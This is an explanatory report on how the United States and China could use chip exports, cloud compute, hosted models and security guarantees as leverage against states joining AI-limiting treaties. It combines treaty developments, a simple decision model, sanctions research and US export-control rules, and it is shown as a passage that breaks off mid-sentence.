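# Access to chips, compute and models as leverage against states joining coalitions to limit AI

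## Coalitions to limit AI and the access that could be withheld

An AI-limit coalition is a group of states that agree to restrict the development or use of some AI systems, with or without the countries that lead in building them. The two leaders, the United States and China, host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an early 2026 essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models between them, and the rest of the world released 13. Smaller states, including rich ones such as Japan and Germany, can agree among themselves to limit AI, but they would still rely on chips, cloud services and models from a country that may not want to join the agreement.

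Suppose a mid-sized state wants to sign a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs. Its ministries rent computing from an American company, its banks use an American model to detect fraud, its universities have ordered American-designed chips, and its air force flies American aircraft. The US government opposes the treaty, and an official could delay the chip licence for six months without any public announcement. Would the state still sign, and could it have prepared beforehand so that signing would do it less harm?

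### What a coalition could limit, and what exists so far

The narrowest kind of coalition would ban certain weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons systems as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention. The person who switches one on may not know which target it will strike, or when. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked governments for a protocol that would prohibit some of these systems and regulate the rest (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

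A more ambitious coalition would limit development itself. It might ban training runs above a set amount of compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models), or models that pass a set test of capability. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. He thinks governments could police a ban because the data centres involved draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images, though he accepts that the necessary hardware might shrink within a few years to a size that monitors would miss.

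Red lines on dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons, would fall somewhere between these two. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to work out such lines with the June 2027 Geneva AI summit in mind, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their commentary.

In early December 2026 no binding agreement of any of these kinds was in force. The closest is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which legal scholars count as the first binding treaty on the subject. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report. Even in force, the convention would limit rather little, because it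 aims to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its wording leaves governments a lot of room. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", a treaty in form that for now works mainly as a signal. The United States signed it early, so its allies could sign without defying Washington.

Political statements are far more common. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment of frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The text creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Neither the United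 States nor China was among the first 22 signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by November (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

Two more texts followed that month. President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies for the Paris Call, whose signatories promised common methods of evaluating models and earlier warning of serious incidents. The US Treasury secretary attended, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported. The declaration, which the Dutch government posted as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), aims to lay foundations for "safe adoption", a goal that falls short of limiting AI. On 23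 November, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Gill had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

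At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But a statement that places no enforceable obligations on its signatories gives a leading state little reason to punish them, so many signatures are weak evidence about what would happen to a binding text.

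Autonomous weapons are the area where states have come closest to negotiating law. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The following month, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument halfway through the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on especially harmful arms, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus. The conference ended on 21 November by giving government experts two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). States that want binding rules sooner would have to write them elsewhere, without the states that object.

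Advocates of middle-power action most often propose making market access depend on safety. Macron told the Barbados summit that market access should be conditional on agreeing to the Paris principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. LaForge and Orr propose much the same for the combined markets of countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members, as does a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint, an Indian newspaper. Such rules would cost American and Chinese companies money, which gives their governments a motive to retaliate. According to ECFR, the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

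### Four kinds of access

A leading state could retaliate by withholding the chips, rented compute, models and security cooperation that it or its companies provide to other states.

The supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few firms. According to Miotti, the American firm Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs. A government can restrict chip exports by refusing licences, delaying them or attaching conditions. Chips already in data centres keep working, so a state that loses its supply falls behind over several years as its hardware ages. The supply chain also runs through smaller states. The Dutch prime minister signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines if it were denied chips.

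Rented compute is processing capacity that a customer uses over a network without owning the machines. American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply most of it outside China, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba offer an alternative. The supplier can close the account, or its government can forbid the service. Either step works much faster than a chip embargo because the customer loses access to machines it already depends on, and perhaps for a time to its stored data. A data centre in the customer's country gives only partial protection if a foreign company owns it and holds the administrator's passwords. The European Union plans to spend €20 billion on facilities with up to 100,000 advanced chips each. According to the ECFR essay, Europe's only current alternatives for training its own models at that scale are American and Chinese technology companies.

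Most people use the best models through the developer's servers, which receive the user's text and send back an answer. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, never leave the company, so it can cut off a customer or a whole country by changing its settings. Governments have used this control too. Miotti writes in Persuasion that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and that Anthropic had to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos, a stronger related model. Miotti is a campaigner who describes the episode only briefly, and it did not involve a treaty, but it is an example of a government cutting off every foreign user of a model at once. Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the weights, so anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it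 for as long as they have the chips.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the Barbados summit that governments should be able to turn off any AI system they buy, as a condition of the purchase. She was worried about systems that misbehave. Her proposal would not protect a government whose supplier turns the system off.

Security cooperation covers defence guarantees, arms and spare parts, shared intelligence and, increasingly, help against cyberattacks. It comes overwhelmingly from the United States, which has mutual-defence treaties with its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia, among others. China's only such treaty is with North Korea. Leaving NATO takes a year's notice, but a US president can order a halt to intelligence sharing, as happened with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. A guarantee can also lose much of its value without any formal step if the protected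 state or its enemy begins to doubt it.

In all four cases, an outsider may find it hard to tell why access stopped. Licences run late for bureaucratic reasons, and companies hold products back on their own judgement. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks, not to punish the foreign governments that went without it.

### Three ways of losing out

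A state that joins a coalition can lose access in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

*Punishment* means that the supplier withdraws access because the state joined, although nothing in the treaty required it to. In 2003 the United States cut off military aid to members of the International Criminal Court that would not sign agreements shielding Americans from the court. The court's statute did not require the cutoff.

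A *conflict of obligations* arises when the treaty forbids something on which the supply or security arrangement depends. The nuclear ban treaty, for example, prohibits members from hosting another country's nuclear weapons, so an ally with American bombs on its soil could not keep them if it joined. An AI treaty might similarly bar members from hosting training runs above a ceiling. An American company with a large data centre in a member state would then have to scale it down or leave, even if Washington had no wish to punish that state. Diplomacy can do little to prevent such a loss, but the treaty's drafters can address it, for instance with an exemption or a long transition.

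A *withheld reward* is new access that goes only to states that stay out. Washington could, for example, give its best licence terms only to partners in Pax Silica, its non-binding framework on AI supply chains, and make staying out of the treaty a condition of partnership. China could do something similar through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026. A state that signed would keep all its existing access but fall behind neighbours that stayed out. This is the hardest of these losses to prove, because a supplier that never makes an offer leaves no record of a refusal.

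### The nuclear comparison

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is a precedent for coalitions to limit AI. States adopted it on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) as the first legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons comprehensively. Members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use them, and have duties to help victims and repair environmental damage. When the treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the remaining countries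 to ratify, allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reported. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

One explanation for NATO's absence is that the allies depend on American protection and feared losing it. If so, dependence on American chips and models might keep the same countries, and others, out of a coalition to limit AI. The rival explanation is that allied governments believe in nuclear deterrence and would have stayed out without pressure. ECFR judged in early 2026 that most middle powers were uninterested in joint AI regulation and put innovation first, so low participation in an AI treaty would not by itself be evidence of coercion either.

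The comparison also has an important weakness, because much AI access would not conflict with the limits a coalition sets. The United States protects its allies with nuclear weapons, which the TPNW rejects, so for many of them joining the treaty would itself create a conflict of obligations. A ban on autonomous weapons, by contrast, would not affect a hospital's cloud contract, and a supplier that cancelled it anyway would be punishing the hospital's government. A cap on training would be closer to the nuclear case, at least for a state that hosts the largest data centres or wants the models they produce.

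### Kinds of evidence

No binding coalition to limit AI is known to have faced threats to withhold chips, compute or models, so the evidence has to be indirect. Theories of economic coercion can show when a threat to cut off access is worth making and when the target should believe it, but only if we know how much each government cares about the outcome, which nobody has measured. Statutes and export rules establish what officials may restrict, but mostly not whether officials would use those powers against a friendly country for signing a treaty.

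Figures on who owns the chips and data centres show how much a state could lose if suppliers cut off its access. They are a poor guide to how likely a cutoff is, since a supplier would also lose customers. Statistical studies of which states joined the nuclear ban treaty or the International Criminal Court cover real decisions made under pressure, but their results are hard to interpret because states choose their allies partly for the same reasons that they choose their treaties.

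The case records lack examples of governments using AI access as leverage to keep states out of a coalition to limit AI. Governments have cut off AI access in disputes unrelated to treaties, and have threatened states over treaties unrelated to AI. Cases also reach the record mostly when a threat becomes public, often because the target resisted. A government that dropped the idea of signing after a private threat would not appear in any list of cases, and in the statistics it would look like a country that was never interested.

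## What theory says about threats to cut off access

Whether a threat keeps a state out of a coalition depends on how much the state wants to join, how much it would lose if the threat were carried out, and how likely it thinks that is. Economists have begun to model such problems formally. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) does so for several types of economic threat. A state's decision whether to sign can be modeled in a single line of algebra.

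### The smaller state's decision

A state joins if

J > q(1 − s)V + X

*J* is what the state gains by joining the treaty instead of staying outside. A country that would enjoy most of the treaty's safety benefits anyway has a small J, even if it thinks the treaty is excellent. *V* is the value of the access that the leading state threatens to withdraw, for as long as the withdrawal would last. *s* is the share of that value the state could replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), by buying elsewhere, running open-weight models or using chips it already owns. *q* is the chance that the leading state carries out the threat if the state joins. The state would then lose (1 − s)V, so its expected loss is q(1 − s)V. *X* is the loss from any conflict of obligations. It isn't multiplied by q because the treaty itself causes it, whatever the leading state does. J, V and X must be in the same units, such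 as billions of dollars.

Suppose J = 1, V = 8, q = 0.3, s = 0.4 and X = 0. These numbers, like the others used below to illustrate the model, are invented. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.6 × 8 = 1.44, which is more than 1, so the state stays out, even though it thinks there is a 70% chance that nothing would happen to it. If it could replace 70% of the access instead of 40%, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 8 = 0.72 and it would join, even though the leading state would be just as determined.

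If the state with s = 0.7 also faces a conflict of obligations, X, worth 0.5, its total cost is 1.22 and it again stays out. If X is larger than J, the state stays out even when q is zero and nobody intends to punish it. A withheld reward, by contrast, works much like a threat, with V as the value of the offer and q as the chance that a state that stayed out would really have received it.

A state that stays out may lose its access anyway, because a new administration tightens the rules or the state quarrels with the supplier over something else. The formula should therefore use only the extra risk that joining brings. If members face a 0.3 chance of being cut off and non-members face 0.1, the extra risk is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.96, and the state from the first example joins.

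CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, described a similar problem with American sanctions over nuclear weapons. A government has less reason to comply if it doubts it will be rewarded. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the first Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed in place. The United States later abandoned a deal that had frozen North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, although North Korea had by then started a secret enrichment programme.

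### The leading state's decision

A threat does the leading state little harm if the target gives in. If the target joins the coalition anyway, the leading state must either back down or carry out the threat, which hurts its own side too. Its companies lose sales, the target may stop cooperating on other matters, such as military bases or controls on chip-making machines, and customers elsewhere may look for another supplier. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) warned that American officials who overestimate the scarcity of their technology could lose deals, market share and influence to China. He noted that Saudi Arabia, which had faced restrictions on buying advanced American chips, was expanding its joint ventures with Chinese companies and had recently invested $400 million in the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI.

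The leading state may accept these losses in the hope that the target will withdraw from the treaty or that the next state will hesitate to join. Punishing a single small signatory does the leading state little harm and may set a useful example, but if it punishes twelve at once, it loses customers in twelve countries and angers twelve governments, some of which may supply things it needs.

Suppose q drops from 0.3 to 0.1 when twelve states join together. With V = 8 and s = 0.4, each faces an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × 8 = 0.48, well below J = 1, so all twelve prefer to be members. But a state that joined alone would still face an expected loss of 1.44, which is more than J. The same governments with the same preferences could therefore end up in either of two stable outcomes. Either no state has joined and none wants to go first, or all twelve have joined and none wants to leave.

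The tipping point depends on how quickly q falls. If it falls in a straight line from 0.3 for one member to 0.1 for twelve, the sixth member faces an expected loss of about 1.00, which is very slightly too much, and the seventh faces 0.92, so a group of six would tend to fall apart while a group of seven would tend to grow. A treaty can reduce the danger of joining early by entering into force only when enough states have ratified it.

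There are at least two reasons to doubt that q falls as the group grows. First, a coalition of twelve is a bigger nuisance to a leading state that opposes limits, so that state's motive to punish grows along with the cost. Second, the leading state could punish selectively. If it intends to make an example of one member and nobody knows which, each of the twelve faces a risk of one in twelve. If everyone can guess which one, that member faces a q close to 1 and an expected loss of 4.8, and it leaves. The remaining members then start to wonder which of them will be punished next. Size protects a coalition only if its members expect to be punished together or not at all, or if they would share the losses of whichever member the leading state picked.

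### Control of network hubs

One government can make s so low even though the world has many computer companies. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains this kind of power by the shape of economic networks. A network is a set of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because the other users and the cheap services are there. Over time, a few hubs handle most of the traffic.

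Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The government can also limit or penalise other countries' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To exploit a hub, a government needs both the hub on its territory and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, with the internet. In finance, the United States and its allies had both the jurisdiction and the institutions, so they could monitor payments and cut others off if they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it had no institutions that let it demand that other states be shut out.

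The theory fits some kinds of AI access better than others. The chip supply has hubs, but TSMC and ASML are outside the United States, so Washington needs either their home governments' cooperation or rules that apply abroad. It can instruct most suppliers of cloud services and hosted models directly. If Miotti's account of the Fable 5 episode is right, American officials now have at least one means of controlling models, of a kind they lacked for the internet. The theory fits open-weight models poorly because downloaded copies can be used without going through the hub. Farrell and Newman make a similar exception for commodities that have many suppliers and need no network.

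Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor gains a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". That advantage shrinks if the others can trade elsewhere. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), chips are not a lasting chokepoint. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, and smaller models are becoming more useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive open-weight models despite the controls.

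That is decent evidence about China, which has its own chip industry and many AI researchers, but weaker evidence about a country of ten million people that imports nearly everything. Such a country could download DeepSeek's models, but it would still need chips to run them and probably could not repeat the work. If China dislikes the treaty too, it may also threaten to cut off any replacements it supplies.

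Leaving a hub is hard for one state on its own, because it would pay more for a worse service. Farrell and Newman point out that a challenger to the hub has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move at the same time. The treaty poses the same coordination problem, which suggests that s also depends on the group. For example, twelve states could pay for a shared data centre that none of them would build alone.

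### Why threats work better against friends

A low s makes a cutoff painful, but the target does not always comply. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) opens with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN imposed sanctions that cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until an army drove it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to make it freeze new settlement construction in the occupied territories. Israel stood to lose far less than Iraq, nobody threatened force, and President George H. W. Bush angered a powerful lobby at home. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and his successor Yitzhak Rabin accepted the American terms that August.

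Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that adversaries and allies respond differently to threats because they expect different amounts of future conflict. A target that expects many more disputes with the sender worries that giving in now will weaken its position next time, so it accepts large losses rather than concede. An ally worries less about that and compares the immediate costs and benefits. The sender is eager to threaten an adversary, even at some loss to itself, but reluctant to threaten an ally unless the cutoff would do little harm to the sender and a lot to the ally. Paradoxically, governments therefore make threats most readily where threats achieve least. Drezner tested these predictions statistically and reported strong support.

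Drezner's opening comparison is less convincing than his statistics, because giving up a conquest, as Iraq was asked to do, is a much larger concession than Israel's stopping building houses. But his theory fits AI access rather well. Losing a mid-sized ally's orders would cost American suppliers little while demand for their chips exceeds supply, and the ally could lose most of its advanced computing. If Drezner is right, American threats to friendly governments would be rarer than threats to hostile ones and much more likely to work.

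This depends on the ally continuing to expect few conflicts. Winter-Levy recalls that JD Vance, then vice-president-elect, had said American involvement in NATO should depend on the European Union loosening its rules for social media platforms. The American pressure on Britain that ECFR described was similar. Using the leverage often could weaken it. A government that expects a new demand every year has a reason to refuse the current one, because giving in shows that pressure works. On Drezner's theory, it would then concede less, and Washington, also expecting more disputes, would threaten it more often.

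A state threatened over a treaty can also give in less visibly than Israel, which had to stop construction in public. The state only has to do nothing, and it can tell its voters that the text was flawed.

### Threats that succeed unseen

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that researchers had long believed sanctions rarely work because they were looking at the wrong cases. In the usual game-theoretic model, the sender makes a threat, and the target concedes or stands firm. If the target stands firm, the sender imposes sanctions or backs down. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would give in once sanctions began does better to give in beforehand. The sanctions that start are therefore mostly aimed at targets determined to resist. The standard data set of the time contained 116 cases, and only five had ended at the threat stage.

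Because secrecy hides successful threats, Drezner studied 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where US procedures make threats explicit. In 69% of the disputes, the United States never imposed sanctions. The target made significant concessions in 66.7% of those cases, compared with 41.7% of the cases in which sanctions began. The gap was widest in labour disputes, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and none of the seven imposed sanctions did. In trade disputes, the gap fell just short of statistical significance even at a lenient threshold.

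These disputes were about tariffs and fishing nets, and a treaty on frontier AI might matter more to both sides. Drezner argues that higher stakes should lower the success rate overall, but that threats should still succeed more often than sanctions. He also accepts that governments may avoid making threats they expect to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are.

A larger study, *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021), gives partial support. It covers 1,412 threats and sanctions between 1945 and 2005. Threats succeeded more often when the target expected a higher cost, but higher costs did not make threats more effective than imposed sanctions. Threats did work better than imposed sanctions when the two states were close in the network of formal alliances. Walentek and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that friendly governments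 can judge each other's resolve and so usually don't make threats that would fail. Their measure of cost is rough, with three grades taken from news coverage. The alliance finding is still relevant, because the cases that matter here involve a leading state and a government that knows it well.

Sometimes the sender does not need to threaten a particular state. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, examined laws Congress passed in the late 1970s that made American sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons more credible. He found that sanctions then did not stop programmes already under way, but the prospect of them kept states that depended on the United States from starting one. Only inward-looking regimes with little to lose still tried, and they ended up under sanctions, so looking only at those regimes would wrongly suggest that the policy had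 failed.

In the model's terms, Congress publicly raised q in advance. A law that automatically ended chip licences for members of an AI treaty would have a similar effect, and might never be applied.

### Control, promotion and leverage

V and q for a given country depend partly on an argument within the United States about what AI exports are for. Winter-Levy interviewed officials, companies and academics in 2024 and sorted their views into three camps, which he admits are crude.

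The control camp wants to keep advanced chips, large data centres and model weights within a small group of close allies. It includes many national security officials and people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. Some of them also argue that more competitors would leave everyone less time for safety testing. The promotion camp, which Winter-Levy calls diffusion, wants American technology to spread as fast as possible before Chinese suppliers establish themselves. Its support comes mainly from business and from analysts who expect AI to change the economy slowly, as electricity did. The leverage camp wants to sell only in return for concessions, but its members disagree about which ones. Some want only AI safety and security commitments, while others would trade chips for votes at the UN, military bases or weaker ties to China.

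These positions would affect an AI-limit coalition differently. Under a control policy, countries outside the club would have little American access to lose, so V would be small and a threat would hardly matter to them. Allies inside the club would have a great deal to lose, and on Drezner's account they are also the most likely to give in. Under a promotion policy, V grows as more countries build on American systems, while q stays low because the government mainly wants to sell. The risk comes later, when another administration with different aims inherits these dependent customers. A leverage policy is the most dangerous for the coalition if the government opposes limits, because it encourages dependence and maintains the threat of a cutoff.

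Policy since then has not settled on any of the three. According to Chatham House, President Biden's "AI Diffusion Rule" restricted access to American chips, President Trump scrapped it in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips while putting a 25% tariff on them, and Congress has meanwhile pushed for tighter rules. Chatham House concludes that allies cannot plan around such a policy and should spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded states. These changes make it hard for a government considering a treaty to put a single number on q, since the treaty would have to outlast several administrations.

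The leverage could also help a coalition. According to Winter-Levy, Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed that the United States use export licences and compute deals to spread safety rules. A country that wanted American chips might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights against theft, and check who rents its large data centres. These requirements are narrower than a cap on training, but the same method could support a cap.

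If the leading state instead threatens those who stay out, the expected loss from a cutoff becomes a reason to join, and a state joins when J + q(1 − s)V > X. Suppose a government dislikes the treaty, with J = −1, and faces the same expected loss of 1.44 as before. With X = 0, the left side is 0.44, so it signs reluctantly. This is roughly what Miller found with nuclear weapons, where dependence on the United States held states to limits that some of them might not have chosen.

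A threat to cut off access can work only if the leading state wants the limits and no rival is willing to supply the states that refuse them. In an online roundtable published by ISSF, a series of reviews in security studies, one reviewer said that Miller had neglected the Soviet Union, which in his view colluded with the United States to stop the spread of the bomb. Others pointed to controls that supplier countries adopted in the same years. If they are right, American pressure worked partly because countries had no other supplier. The United States or China would have the same problem pushing states into AI limits if the other kept selling to them.

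### The missing numbers

The model shows which quantities matter but not how large they are. Ownership figures for chips and data centres help estimate V, but what a country pays for a service is a poor guide to what it would lose without it. A hospital may pay very little for a cloud service and still be unable to operate for a week if the service stops.

The value of s depends on how long the state has to adjust. A ministry might replace almost none of its rented computing in a month and most of it in five years, so a sudden cutoff is a different threat from one announced well ahead. The value also falls if several states are cut off together and compete for the same spare chips.

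There is no good way to measure q. In the data that Walentek and colleagues used, governments imposed sanctions in 60% of the cases in which they had threatened them, but that figure cannot be used directly as q. Some targets gave in first, so the rate among those that stood firm was probably higher. However, the data cover disputes in which a government had already decided that a threat was worth making, and it may not decide that when an ally signs a treaty. Even the officials who would make the decision may not know what they would do.

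The state has to act on its own estimate of q. With V = 8, s = 0.4 and J = 1, it joins if it puts q at 0.2 and stays out if it puts q at 0.22. No government can estimate its ally's intentions that precisely, so near the threshold the decision may depend more on how cautious its ministers are than on anything the leading state has said.

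## What the legal texts allow governments to restrict

The law already settles much of what officials could do to punish a friendly country for signing a treaty that limits AI, and how fast, though they may not know in advance whether they would do so. The main American and Chinese rules on AI exports don't mention such treaties, but several let officials refuse an export for reasons of foreign policy or national interest, which is probably broad enough to cover signing one. However, the published reasoning behind the American rules is nearly all about China. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave the modernisation of China's military as its reason for tightening chip controls (BIS, 2023).

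### How an American export licence works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US government can control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does most of this through regulations. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what. Most goods don't need one. When a licence is required, the seller applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application and object.

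Officials have 90 days to decide on a licence application or pass it up towards the president. Some steps pause this deadline, including negotiations over assurances from the buyer's government, so an application can lawfully take much longer. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. In January 2026 it opened a route for certain chips to reach China. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments at half the volume that the product's American customers received and required the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. The cap protects the supply of American buyers, so licence conditions can evidently serve aims other than keeping chips away from an army. After granting a licence, BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice.

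American law would probably let officials refuse a licence because the buyer's country had joined a coalition to limit AI, if they thought the coalition's treaty harmed American interests. The 2018 act allows controls on items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, and controls that significantly further American foreign policy. The chip licence requirements rest partly on the second ground, since BIS maintains them "in support of U.S. foreign policy", according to eCFR's *Regional stability*, the online text of the regulation.

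The refusal would be hard to challenge. The act exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary procedures for contesting agency action in court, although a company could still argue that BIS had exceeded the act or violated the constitution. The government waiting for the chips would have even less recourse. It could complain to the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid export bans, but the United States would invoke the national security exception, which it regards as a matter for its own judgement. The organisation's appeal body has also not functioned since 2019.

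### Chips made abroad, and letters to single companies

The US government can decide who receives many of the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It does this through foreign direct product rules, which apply American export controls to an item made abroad if the plant used certain American technology, software or equipment and the item meets the rule's other conditions. Advanced chip plants all depend on American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has extended these rules several times, for instance in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, and a covered chip stays covered after someone abroad builds it into a server, as National Law Review (2026) explains.

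Under these controls, a country that designs its own AI chips would still depend on Washington if it needed TSMC to make them. Since November 2026, foundries and packaging companies have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or one of two groups of favoured countries can obtain "authorised" status. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this excludes Israeli designers, who face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

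BIS can also send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence for certain products or destinations, and the requirement can take effect when the letter arrives. Nvidia received such a letter about China and Russia in August 2022. A year later it told investors that the government had also required licences for sales to some customers elsewhere, including in some Middle Eastern countries. No regulation naming those countries had appeared, and the public learned of the change because Nvidia has to report such changes to its shareholders.

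The November 2026 rule also lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain persons or destinations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The stated ground is an unacceptable risk that the items will end up in a data centre serving restricted customers. An official who sent such a notice because a country had joined a treaty would have to stretch that ground, but a notice would still be the quickest and least visible way to stop chips going to a new coalition member.

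### The AI Diffusion Rule and the draft that followed it

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but exempted the eighteen countries that Washington trusted most: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, together with Macau, would have been refused almost all licences. All other countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, fell between these two groups.

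A middle country could receive the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Small orders, up to about 1,700 chips per buyer per year, did not count towards the cap, and approved data-centre operators could install more under separate limits. The Biden administration also offered to double the national cap for governments that signed agreements aligning their export controls, clean-energy plans and technology security with those of the United States. Governments that declined would miss out on this reward but keep their original allowance. The agreements did not concern AI treaties, but a later administration could have added a promise to stay out of one without redesigning the scheme.

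The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, except to favoured destinations. Models with published weights were exempt. Earlier American export controls had concentrated on the machines used to produce such models, and this was the first attempt to license the models themselves.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. The episode is mixed evidence for a government estimating its risk. Allied objections probably helped to stop a rule that would have divided the world into three groups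 of countries, but during the four months it was pending, countries could not know that it would fail.

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement that came closer to trading access for concessions. According to press reports in March, the draft would have required the government of any buyer seeking 200,000 or more of the newest chips to give security assurances and match the purchase with investment in American AI. The department withdrew the draft from review later that month, and the rule that BIS later issued has no investment condition. The draft shows that officials were willing, at least on paper, to attach conditions other than security to large orders, though many governments would agree to invest more readily than they would make a promise about treaties.

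### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The current rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order. It deals mainly with a gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting time on them in Malaysia or Indonesia. The press had focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm with data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed had spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia's chips within two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and it denies that any of them went to China.

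The rule measures computing in *total processing performance*, or TPP. For a single chip, this is

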